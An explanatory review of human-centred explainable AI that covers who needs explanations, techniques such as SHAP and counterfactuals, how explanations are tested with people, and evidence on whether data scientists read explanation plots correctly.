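# Human-centred explainable AI: what people need from explanations, and how explanations fare in use

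## Who asks AI systems for explanations, and what they are given

Explainable AI (XAI) is the effort to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most current systems learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and a large model stores what it has learned as millions of numbers that even its makers cannot read as reasons. Researchers have developed many techniques that compute some account of why a model gave a particular output. Human-centred XAI is the study of who wants these explanations, for what purpose, and whether they help.

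Suppose hospital software estimates each patient's risk of heart failure from their medical record. The average estimate is 10%, but one woman's is 50%, so the software alerts the ward. The engineer who trained the model wants to know which entries in her record raised the estimate, since one may be a typing error. The doctor wants the relevant factors in order of importance, a comparison with other patients, and some idea of how the risk would change if a factor did. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar list for this kind of warning. The patient wants to know how worried she should be and what to do now. The hospital manager has to decide whether the system is good enough to keep. A regulator examines the training data, the errors across many patients, and the record of decisions by software and staff that shows who was responsible.

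All five are stakeholders, meaning people with a reason to want an explanation because they build, use or oversee the system or live with its results. An engineer could work with a printout of the model's internal weights, but it would be useless to the patient.

Researchers were slow to start from that difference. Several decades ago, rule-based "expert systems" could already print out their chain of inference, but users often found the printout little help. The current wave of research owes much to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which drew up an explainable AI programme aimed at end users in 2015, as Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) recount in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. The briefing for would-be contractors, Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), already listed the psychology of explanation beside the technical work. In 2017, the year the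 programme began, the computer scientist Tim Miller surveyed more than 250 social-science publications on how people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuition of what a good explanation is. Ehsan and Riedl (2020) named the approach in *Human-centered Explainable AI* and posed its central question, "explainable to whom?"

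### Finding out what people need

One way to answer Ehsan and Riedl is to sort people by role. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, list five groups, which match the five people in the hospital: developers who debug the model, managers who decide whether to adopt it, decision-makers who act on its output, people whose lives it affects, and regulators who audit it. Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, list three groups. A transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE also lists five, but these include bystanders, accident investigators and expert witnesses.

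Gerlings, Jensen and Shollo (2021), in *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?*, followed a Nordic start-up for six months while it built a tool to grade COVID-19 from lung X-rays. They identified four groups with different concerns: the development team, medical experts, decision-makers and a wider audience. Their evidence came from seven of the company's employees. No hospital was using the tool yet, so the researchers did not interview radiologists, intensive-care doctors or patients, and learned about those people's needs only second-hand.

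A more basic weakness of role lists is that one person's needs change. Liao and Varshney note that a doctor wants an overview of the system when learning to use it, and the reasons behind a particular score when treating a patient. In interviews by Hoffman and colleagues, discussed in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025), people took on the viewpoints of roles other than their own. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh and colleagues, 2021) instead describes people by what they know and what they want to achieve. Their knowledge can be formal, practical or personal, and can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider setting. Their aims can be long-term goals (understanding the model), more immediate objectives (contesting a decision) or specific tasks (checking whether a prediction is reliable). This scheme can describe a patient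 who is also a statistician more easily than a list of roles can.

The other way is to collect the questions people ask. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 IBM designers who worked on AI products, including clinical tools, supply-chain software and chatbots. Beforehand, they wrote cards with the questions that existing techniques could answer. Each designer picked a product, listed the questions its users asked, and then went through the cards. The interviews produced 170 user questions. Of these, 124 fit the cards' categories and 22 had no general bearing on AI. In the other 24, users asked about things the cards didn't cover: how the system changes over time, what a term meant, or how it had worked out for other people.

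The result was the XAI Question Bank, which groups questions into nine categories. Liao and Varshney match each category to techniques for answering its questions, and the table shows how their matches apply to the warning on the ward.

| Category | The question on the ward | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the system arrive at its scores in general? | The main factors, or simple rules that approximate the model |
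| Why | Why is this patient at 50%? | The weight of each factor, or similar past patients |
| Why not | Why high risk, when I expected low? | The features that separate her from a low-risk patient |
| How to be that | What would have to differ for the warning to go away? | The smallest change that alters the output |
| How to still be this | How far could her results shift with the warning still in place? | Ranges or rules that guarantee the same output |
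| What if | What would the score be with a normal pulse? | A rerun of the model with that input changed |
| Performance | How often are these warnings right? | Accuracy figures, confidence in this prediction, known weak spots |
| Data | Which patients did the model learn from? | Notes on the source, size, coverage and gaps of the data |
| Output | What should I do with the score? | Guidance on what the score covers and how to use it |

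"Why" questions came up for every product, and designers often ranked them first. People mostly asked them after a surprise. This agrees with one of Miller's main findings, that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened usually means why P happened instead of Q, which they expected. *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (2017), which also draws on his survey, adds that contrastive answers are practical because they need only the difference between the two cases and can leave out every cause they share. Many explanation techniques don't provide contrastive answers. One IBM designer, whose tool predicted clothing sales, complained that an explanation would attribute a poor forecast to a garment's boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would have done any better.

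The reason behind an output can also determine what the user does next. In the supply-chain product, users could do nothing about a delay caused by weather, but a delay with a smaller cause might need only a phone call.

Questions about performance repeatedly ranked near the bottom, which surprised the researchers. Designers thought lay users would struggle with accuracy percentages, and worried that accuracy on test data would not match what users saw in practice. "What if" and "how to be that" also ranked low, with only three user questions between them. These rankings deserve some caution because they are designers' reports of what users want, all from one company. Few commercial products at the time offered what-if tools, so users had little reason to ask for one. The question bank is more useful as a checklist for talking to users than as a measure of demand. Liao, Pribić and colleagues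 (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, used it that way for a tool that predicts adverse events in healthcare, starting from users' questions and then choosing the technique.

### The main kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as this patient's 50%. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall.

The most common kind of local explanation is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results. The weights serve as the explanation, and they describe the model's behaviour only for records similar to this patient's.

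For images, the usual equivalent is a heat map, an overlay that marks the regions with the most influence on the output. Gerlings and colleagues describe how researchers use heat maps on lung X-rays to check that the model responds only to the lungs. The technique began as a debugging tool for engineers, and it can be very good for that purpose. Gilpin and colleagues give the example of a heat map over cancer images that highlights the name of the hospital, which accurately shows that the model is faulty.

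A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the warning would not have appeared if the patient's blood pressure had been below a certain value. Search methods look for the smallest such change, and some are limited to changes a person could make. These explanations suit someone who wants a different result, such as a patient hoping to lower her risk.

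Explanation by similar examples shows past cases that resemble the present one. The doctor might see three earlier patients whom the model also scored as high risk, or a near-identical patient whom it scored as low. One of the IBM designers worked on tools for natural-resource analysts. These analysts already reasoned by analogy, so the designer expected examples to help them more than a list of weights.

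A global description can be a ranking of the inputs that matter most across all patients, or a small decision tree trained to imitate the large model. Many authors also count documentation of the training data and the error rates as global description. The decision tree only approximates the large model, and Liao and Varshney warn that it will leave out some corner cases. This is a problem on a ward, because doctors often ask for an explanation when a case is unusual. An alternative is to use a simple model from the start. On tidy data with meaningful inputs, simple models can be as accurate as opaque ones, but developers often choose an opaque model because it takes less work to prepare.

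None of this determines the explanation interface, which is the screen, text or dialogue through which the person receives the explanation. The same attribution scores can appear as a bar chart of 40 factors or as a sentence that names two. Miller's survey supports using the sentence, since people normally pick out one or two causes and do not expect a complete list.

### Sharing out a risk score

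The best-known attribution method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output.

Say the patient's record has two notable entries: a doctor ordered an urgent heart scan overnight (A), and the patient's pulse is irregular (B). With neither entry, the model's output is the baseline, 10%. The output rises to 30% with A alone, 20% with B alone, and 50% with both. The task is to divide the full 40-point increase between A and B.

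How much each factor adds depends on which comes first. If A enters first, the risk goes from 10% to 30% and then to 50%, so A adds 20 percentage points and B adds 20. If B enters first, the risk goes from 10% to 20% and then to 50%, so B adds 10 and A adds 30. SHAP averages each factor's contribution over all the orders, so A gets (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 points and B gets (20 + 10) / 2 = 15, which sum to the total rise of 40. Equivalently, A adds 20 points on its own and B adds 10, and SHAP equally divides the remaining 10, which appear only when both are present.

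For *M* factors the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where *S* runs over every set of factors that leaves out factor *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's output when only the factors in *S* are known. Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only additive way of sharing the credit that meets three conditions. The shares and the baseline must sum to the output. A missing factor must get nothing. And if the model changes so that a factor adds at least as much as before, whatever the other factors are, its share must not fall. LIME with its usual settings can break the first or the third.

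The guarantee is about arithmetic, and it depends on *f(S)*, which is hard to define because most models cannot run with an input missing. SHAP therefore averages the output over values the unknown factors might take. A common shortcut treats the factors as independent. But urgent scans and irregular pulses tend to occur together, so the shortcut gives the model combinations that are rare in real patients. With 30 factors there are more than a billion subsets, so exact calculation is also slow and the software has to estimate.

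SHAP values such as these 25 points describe the model. Removing A would lower the output by 30 points, not 25, to 20%, so a doctor with a what-if question needs a different calculation. The 25 points also don't mean that A causes heart failure. The model has picked up that doctors order urgent scans for patients they are worried about, so cancelling the scan would lower the score without helping the patient's heart. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that a plausible explanation may not match any causal structure, and they consider this useful because the mismatch can alert people to a problem. On the ward, though, someone has to notice the mismatch, and the bar chart looks the same whether or not there is one.

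### Testing whether an explanation helps

Doshi-Velez and Kim also sorted tests of explanations into three levels. Functionally grounded evaluation, the least expensive, involves no people. The researcher picks a measurable stand-in for clarity, such as how few factors an explanation uses, and shows that a method does well on it. The result means little unless someone has already checked that the stand-in tracks what people understand. Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often lay volunteers, a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, or reading a patient's record with an explanation and guessing what the model predicted. Application-grounded evaluation uses the real task, real data and people who do that task professionally, so doctors would diagnose patients with the explanation in front of them. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept a shortened version of the task at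 this level. They also ask for a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation from another human would have helped.

Researchers have a reason to stay on the lower levels, since doctors' time is expensive, but the results may not hold at higher levels. Liao and Varshney cite work by Buçinca and colleagues which found that results on guess-the-model tasks can be a poor guide to how people perform on actual decisions. One likely reason is that volunteers asked only to study an explanation give it far more attention than a busy user would. Even an application-grounded test can fall short of ordinary use, for example when doctors work through real records in a quiet room with software that never runs on a ward. An operational system is one in daily use whose outputs feed into real decisions. Liao and Varshney wrote in 2022 that successful examples of explanation in real applications were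 still relatively scarce.

A test should also compare people who see a prediction and its explanation with people who see only the prediction. The difference in their results is the explanation's incremental effect. If doctors given both do better than doctors given neither, the prediction alone may account for all of the improvement. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes an evaluation plan that included this comparison. Users worked with the same system with explanations, without them, and with only part of them, and a conventional system served as a further control.

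Researchers classify measures of explanations in different ways. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) separates measures of how people perceive a system from measures of how they perform the task. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) sorts the measures found across 100 articles into six categories. The most important distinction is between what people say about an explanation (that it satisfied them, that they trust the system) and what they do with it, including how well they can predict the model's behaviour, when they follow the model, and how good their decisions are.

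People quite often trust or prefer explanations that are not accurate or useful. Gilpin and colleagues describe a 1978 psychology experiment in which people accepted empty reasons if they were phrased as reasons. Liao and Varshney report a similar result for a nutrition app, where people trusted meaningless explanations about as much as real ones. Ehsan and Riedl trained a neural network to produce spoken-style reasons for the moves of a program that played the arcade game *Frogger*. Viewers generally preferred the more detailed reasons, but those drew on the whole screen, including parts that the game-playing program did not take into account. Turek reports that people in DARPA's user studies preferred systems with explanations, but that the explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to help. Liao and Varshney also describe an experiment on apartment prices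 by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which showing people the workings of a model made them worse at spotting its mistakes.

For people who act on a model's output, the aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Counting how often they agree with the system cannot measure this. In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no warnings, 80 are right. Without explanations, a doctor follows 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so she makes 70 correct decisions. With explanations, she follows 70 of the right ones and all 20 of the wrong ones. Her agreement with the system rises from 70% to 90%, and she would probably report more trust on a questionnaire. But she still makes 70 correct decisions, and she now catches none of the system's errors instead of 10.

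To do better, she would have to recognise faulty reasoning, which takes medical knowledge and time as well as an explanation. Liao and Varshney report that studies have repeatedly found that showing how uncertain the model is about each prediction is more effective for this purpose than giving a local explanation.

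## How often explanations are tested with people and in working systems

Several groups have tried to count how often researchers test explanations on people. By far the lowest figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. The team, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, spent three months with a professional librarian refining a search of Scopus, a large database of academic papers.

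### The count behind "fewer than 1%"

The search returned 18,254 papers on explainable AI, including preprints. Adding terms that suggest human testing, such as "human feedback" or "user interview", cut the list to 253. Three people with a background in the field then scored each paper and set aside 16 as off topic (surveys of the field and philosophical arguments, for example), which left 237. In 128 of these, the researchers had run some kind of study with people. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

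The other 109 papers used terms for human testing in the title or abstract but did not test their explanations on anyone. Some authors said their method was explainable by design and saw no need to test it. Others based their claims on having trained a model on data from people or compared its output with human annotations.

Even the 128 papers only had to meet a low standard. Thirteen gave no number of participants, and three gave only an approximate one. Many recruited college students, who are a poor substitute if the eventual users are pilots or doctors. A number of papers relied on two or three experts. Suh and colleagues also found many evaluations in which participants only had to answer "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" or choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. Since people often accept even empty explanations,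 a "yes" is very weak evidence that a system is explainable.

The 0.7% is a minimum, although the paper's title presents it as an estimate. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, and the calculation counts them all as untested because their titles and abstracts lacked the right words. To be picked for reading, an abstract had to contain a word like "human" or "user", followed almost at once by one like "experiment", "trial", "evaluation" or "interview". The list omits "study", even though "user study" is the field's usual name for a test with people. An abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 40 nurses" would be missed, as would one that said only "we interviewed 12 radiologists".

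Suh and colleagues anticipated the objection in general terms, replying that even if their search had undercounted tenfold, only 7% of the papers would have tested anything on people. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an opinion paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies. That is nearly five times as many as the Scopus search found, and would be 3.3% of its total. The two teams drew on different pools of papers, so the percentage is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a tenfold allowance is reasonable.

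### What reviewers find when they read the papers

The share is much higher in reviews that go through a smaller set of papers one by one. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at 12 leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22% included a user study, 58% reported a computed measure of quality, and a third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked sensible. Computed measures became slightly more common over the period, while the share with a user study stayed at around 20%.

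Narrower surveys give similar results. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) cites one on contrastive explanations, in which 21% of the methods had been tested in human experiments. Suh and colleagues cite a review of explanations for reinforcement learning (systems that learn by trial and error), in which 8 of 25 papers included user testing.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) made the most recent count, in *Position*, another ICML opinion paper. They found user studies in 11% of 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model read the papers, and its answers matched their own in 22 of 25 spot checks. The 11% can't be compared directly with the earlier 22%, because the conferences are different and almost a fifth of the newer papers concern mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, which often isn't aimed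 at end users. The count also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

At the leading conferences, roughly one in ten to one in five explainable AI papers include a user study, so "fewer than 1%" is not a fair description of the field. The Scopus total is so much larger that it probably includes many papers that only apply an existing tool such as SHAP to a new dataset, and few of those would contain a user study.

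More worryingly, only 23% of the user studies in the review by Nauta and colleagues involved domain experts. That is about 16 of 312 papers, or 5%. Even a study with experts can take place in conditions very different from those of their work.

### From the laboratory to a live ward

A stronger criticism is that even studies with people seldom take place in working systems. The table describes the several steps between a laboratory experiment and a proper test in a working system, using the example of the hospital software that warns of heart failure.

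| Step | What happens | What nobody knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy users | Online volunteers read a patient record with an explanation and guess the risk | Whether people with medical training would respond in the same way |
| Real users on past cases | Doctors judge 40 old records, with the software's score and explanation beside each | Whether they would do the same on a night shift with patients waiting |
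| Live use without randomisation | The hospital switches explanations on for everyone, and researchers log decisions and interview staff | Whether the explanations caused any change they see |
| Live randomised trial | A random half of the doctors see warnings with explanations, and the other half see the same warnings alone | Whether the result holds in another hospital |

Proxy users lack motivation as well as knowledge. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, deciding on college admissions when this isn't their job. People with no stake in a task put in less effort, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what admissions staff would do. The same survey finds that the studies with the most consistent results tend to use very realistic tasks. Ma adds that most experiments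 use public datasets, which may not resemble a real organisation's data, and that participants make decisions without doing the rest of the job, which normally affects how people see the system.

Testing explanations on doctors using old patient records ensures that participants have the relevant medical knowledge. Unlike in a live system, researchers also know how each case turned out and can include wrong warnings without harming anyone. On the ward, a doctor who acts on a correct warning may prevent the heart failure that the software predicted, making the warning look like a false alarm.

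What old records in a single session cannot show is the effect of repetition. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, split the effect of an algorithm's advice into two parts:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{immediate effect} + \text{habituation effect}$$

The immediate effect is the difference between doctors who get the advice for the first time today and doctors who have never had it. The habituation effect is the difference between doctors who have had it all along and these first-time users. For example, doctors without the software might make 70 correct decisions in 100, first-time users 80, and doctors who have used it for three months 74, because they have begun to ignore its frequent alerts. The immediate effect is then +10, the habituation effect is −6, and the total effect is +4. A one-afternoon experiment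 would measure only the immediate effect, so it would overstate the benefit to a hospital that had used the software for three months.

Wang and Baiocchi wrote about recommendations, but their arithmetic also applies to explanations. A doctor may study a bar chart of risk factors closely in her first week and never look at it again. Habituation can also help, if she gradually learns which explanations accompany bad predictions.

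Repetition also complicates the design of a live trial. If the software randomly decides for each patient whether to show an explanation, what a doctor learns from the explained cases affects how she handles the others, which biases the comparison. Assigning each doctor to one condition avoids this, but usually takes more doctors. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some doctors always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it on staggered dates. Researchers can use the doctors who stop to test whether using the tool has changed how well people decide without it.

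### How many studies reach each step

None of the recent reviews sorts explanation studies by these four steps, so the numbers have to come from reviews written for other purposes.

Healthcare has the best coverage. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) searched five databases for user evaluations of explanations and narrowed the results to 274 papers on health. They then excluded 84 that had no user study, 39 that didn't evaluate the explanation, 19 that simulated the AI instead of using a trained model, and 18 whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training judging breast cancer predictions. They also dropped papers that omitted details of the study or had no AI component. The remaining 82 tested real models with suitable users rather than proxies, but Donoso-Guzmán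 and colleagues still think the practical value of explanations has not been validated enough in real-world settings.

A smaller review, *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026), collected 16 studies of what hospital staff thought of software with explanations. Eleven involved a prototype or a system the hospital had not yet introduced, and one involved a system that was close to going live. In the remaining four, staff were already using the software, which predicted malnutrition, sepsis, delirium or general deterioration.

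Those four studies belong on the third step. Each gathered the views of 15 to 20 people through interviews or a focus group. These methods are good for learning what annoys staff about a system, but they cannot isolate what the explanation added, because everyone had the same software. Van Dort and colleagues only included studies with qualitative findings, so a trial that reported only numerical results could not have appeared in their review.

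*A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (2026) cites an analysis of 62 studies of clinical decision support, none of which evaluated explanation fidelity, clinicians' trust or usability in a real-world setting. It also cites a review of 69 cancer studies, 83% of which had excluded clinicians. Real-world evaluation cannot be entirely absent for hospital software, since staff in the four live studies were discussing systems they used at work, but four interview studies are weak counter-evidence.

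Outside healthcare, the counts are less informative. In *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) counted 53 controlled experiments, 28 sets of interviews and 18 user observations, but gave no separate figure for systems in daily use. In their list of what researchers measured, trust came up 33 times and task performance 14 times. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 107 experiments, starts from the premise that researchers and practitioners lack a clear account of how explanations lead to real-world outcomes.

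Wang and Baiocchi again provide the nearest thing to a count for the top step. They reviewed randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published between January 2023 and June 2026, and found 274 (the match with the 274 healthcare papers is a coincidence). Of these, 206 (75%) took place in a laboratory or used written cases, and 68 (25%) took place in real working settings. An AI research tool did the first pass, and one of the two researchers corrected it by hand. The tool made many mistakes about the trials' size and design, but the hand check changed the type of setting for only six trials, so the 25% is probably about right for the trials they found.

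However, the 68 trials tested algorithmic help in general. To qualify, a trial had to compare people who had the algorithm with people who did not. This rule would exclude a trial that compared only a warning plus explanation with the same warning alone, although that comparison measures what the explanation adds. The number of live trials of explanations therefore can't be determined from the review. Some live tests do exist, including ones with counsellors in public job centres and sales staff at LinkedIn.

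The 68 trials show that live randomised trials are feasible. Researchers ran them within three and a half years, and more than half of all the trials in the review were in medicine, where the obstacles are probably greatest. On this evidence, explanation research does seem to have mostly stayed out of operational systems, though nobody has counted directly, and it is harder to argue that this was unavoidable. Even in this better-tested area, only 51 of the 274 trials examined how the effect changed as people got used to the algorithm, or what happened after they lost access to it.

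### Whether cheaper tests are good enough

Pičulin and colleagues argue that only studies with people can establish the value of explainable AI, because its purpose is to meet the needs of people and societies. Much of the user research they examined was too weak to do this. Most of the 607 papers fell short on basics such as reproducibility and comparison with a baseline, and their participants and conditions had little resemblance to those in real use. Most also lacked a placebo, an explanation that looks right but has no useful content. Without one, an experiment cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of being given any reason at all. Pičulin and colleagues call for higher standards, more credit for researchers who run good user studies, and less reliance on computed scores.

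Nauta and colleagues set out most of the serious arguments against testing explanations on people. Small changes to an explanation method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, and testing them all on people would take too much time and money. Crowd-work platforms often pay badly, and critics say that the results of user studies rarely replicate. Testing an immature method on people may also be premature or unethical. On a hospital ward, for example, a persuasive but faulty explanation could lead a doctor to accept a wrong warning.

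The best argument for computed tests is that people are bad at spotting a false explanation. Nauta and colleagues describe work by Adebayo and colleagues on heat maps that looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without using any model. Someone who sees the outline of a bird light up will naturally conclude that the model relied on the bird. A computer can check this by scrambling the model's internal numbers and producing the heat map again. If the map hardly changes, it was not describing the model. A changed map does not prove that the explanation is good, but the check catches a fault that satisfied users would miss. User studies can even make the problem worse, because participants tend to favour simple explanations that fit their expectations over ones that describe the model more accurately.

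In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly therefore recommend confirming that an explanation is mathematically sound before showing it to users. That order seems right, but it is a problem when researchers stop after the first step. A high score for correctness is supposed to mean that people will understand the model better, but Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that nobody before them had tested this link in an experiment with controlled levels of correctness.

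Studies with proxy tasks and users can help narrow down which explanations to test in more realistic settings. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes one such study on academic peer review. Large conferences use software to shortlist reviewers for each paper, and a senior reviewer, usually short of time, picks from the list. The study tested whether highlighted text would help with that choice. Highlighting similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile worked better than either no highlighting or a standard explanation of the matching model. The researchers then planned to move to more realistic peer-review settings.

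Testing an explanation is likely to cost more than testing the prediction it accompanies, because its effect is likely to be smaller and so takes more decisions to detect. Suppose a warning raises the share of correct decisions from 70% to 80%, and an explanation adds another two points. With the usual 5% risk of a false positive and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial of the warning needs about 290 decisions in each group, while a trial of the explanation needs about 6,000. It needs even more if a few doctors make all the decisions, since each doctor's decisions tend to be similar. The explanation is easier to test safely, though, because patients in both groups get the warning.

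Some problems appear only in a working system, however carefully researchers design the earlier steps. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods on a recent project. Only four had run a user study, and 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Thirteen had trouble fitting explanations into people's workflows. A doctor who has to open a second screen to see the bar chart may never do so, and an experiment that puts the chart in front of her will not detect this.

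## Data scientists and company engineers

Data scientists and engineers should be the easiest group to serve, because they choose their own explanation tools and can run them whenever they like. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) asked organisations how they used explanations and found that data scientists and engineers were the main users.

### What companies used explanations for

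The interviews covered about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used such tools, although about a third of them came from universities, think tanks and other non-profits. Most of their organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry, so they were probably keener on explanations than most.

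The data scientists without tools mainly wanted help debugging, such as finding out why a model did badly on certain inputs and which inputs they could drop. One team could already measure how far each input had drifted since training, but couldn't tell whether the model relied on the drifting inputs. Finance teams also had to get every model through an internal audit.

Organisations that used explanations mostly gave them to engineers and data scientists checking a model before release. Of the eight deployments Bhatt and colleagues list, five served engineers and three served loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators. None served the people the model made decisions about. The closest case was a company working with lenders, where support staff could use SHAP-style scores to answer a customer's questions.

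One reason for this was that explanations often clashed with what subject experts expected. A company that analysed drivers' faces had a model for detecting raised cheeks, and its heat maps showed that the model relied on the mouth, because people who raise their cheeks are usually smiling. An engineer can use that to fix the model, but a customer would just see a strange explanation. Some organisations also worried that explanations would leak details of the training data.

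Speed was another obstacle. An insurer wanted to tell drivers which past customers had most affected their premiums. It used influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training record counted for more. The calculation involves a matrix with a row and a column for every adjustable number in the model, so a model with a million such numbers needs a matrix with a trillion entries. The calculation was too slow to offer to customers. When the insurer did run it, many of the most influential records were outliers, unusual drivers who affected everybody's premium, so they would have been a poor answer to a customer's question even if the calculation had been fast.

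### Whether data scientists could read the plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested in three stages whether data scientists understand the explanations they read. In the first, they interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their everyday work. In the second, they built six of these problems into a task and watched 11 people attempt it.

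Each participant received data from the 1994 US census, a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and one of two tools. Five people used SHAP plots. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so the user can look at the curves directly without a second method to explain the model.

| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Noticed by, out of 11 |
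|---|---|---|
| Missing values | For 10% of high earners, the age was replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Education appeared twice, in two formats | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours came in broad bands, such as 30–60 | 3 |
| Out-of-date data | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
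| Too few cases to debug from | A question asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

Participants noticed about two and a half of the six problems on average, counting any mention of confusion or a need for more testing as noticing. This average overstates how well they did, because the questions about old data and the 20 wrong predictions practically revealed the problem. The four faults in the data itself gave the group 44 chances to notice something, and they did so 11 times.

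They were still confident, rating their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user saw the spike at age 38 that the researchers had planted and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran a separate statistical test on age, found that the result matched the plot, and gave the highest confidence rating. The result was bound to match because the test used the same faulty data. Several people trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

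In the third stage, 197 data scientists answered a survey about the same data, models and tools. For about half of them, Kaur and colleagues had rearranged the input names on the plots so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident in the model than the other group, but found the explanations just as reasonable and rated the model just as ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents thought it was ready.

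Few of them could read the plots properly. When asked what the score axis meant on the plot for a single prediction, 5.6% described it accurately and 55% did not understand it at all. Many confused the score with the model's prediction. GAM users read their plots more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding. The comparison is imperfect because the two tools displayed different models, and most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which develops the GAM software.

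A bigger gap is that nobody in the study did the task without a tool, so the study can't show what effect the explanations had, or whether the plots distracted people from faults they would otherwise have caught. The participants also hadn't built the model and mostly didn't know the data. Someone who had worked with those records for months might have spotted the three names for federal employees straight away. The participants' overconfidence is harder to excuse, since they all had a tutorial that explained the scores.

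### What practitioners report now

Both studies are from 2020, before large language models became everyday products. Newer research on practitioners consists mostly of interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of company staff who work on fairness, privacy, explainability and related problems. Of these, 106 used interviews, while only three used contextual inquiry, which involves watching people at work, as Kaur and colleagues did, and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of the evidence is therefore what practitioners say, with very little on how well they read a plot. According to the review, companies have adopted more toolkits and guidelines since 2019, but these often fit poorly with particular products and ways of working.

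The reasons people give for wanting explanations may have shifted. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 industry practitioners and academic researchers who work on language software. Thirteen wanted explanations at least partly to justify a model's output, often to win over clients and users, while about half mentioned debugging. SHAP and LIME were still the most common methods, and 11 of the 15 said the methods they used did not meet their needs. A sample of 15 can't establish a trend, and wanting to justify a model to clients doesn't mean showing them explanations. But the interviews suggest that some of the dissatisfaction comes from using debugging tools to persuade outsiders.

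Responses to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues were more positive than the interviews. Of the 34 respondents, 26 said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly with a recent project. The two findings are compatible, because a method can help and still fall short, and people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer. Only six respondents worked in industry.

Their habits look much like those of 2020. As reasons for picking a method, 18 cited easy implementation or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and 10 cited rigorous research. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those assumed they were because the results matched their expectations. This seems similar to the reasoning of the data scientist who thought the spike at age 38 made sense.

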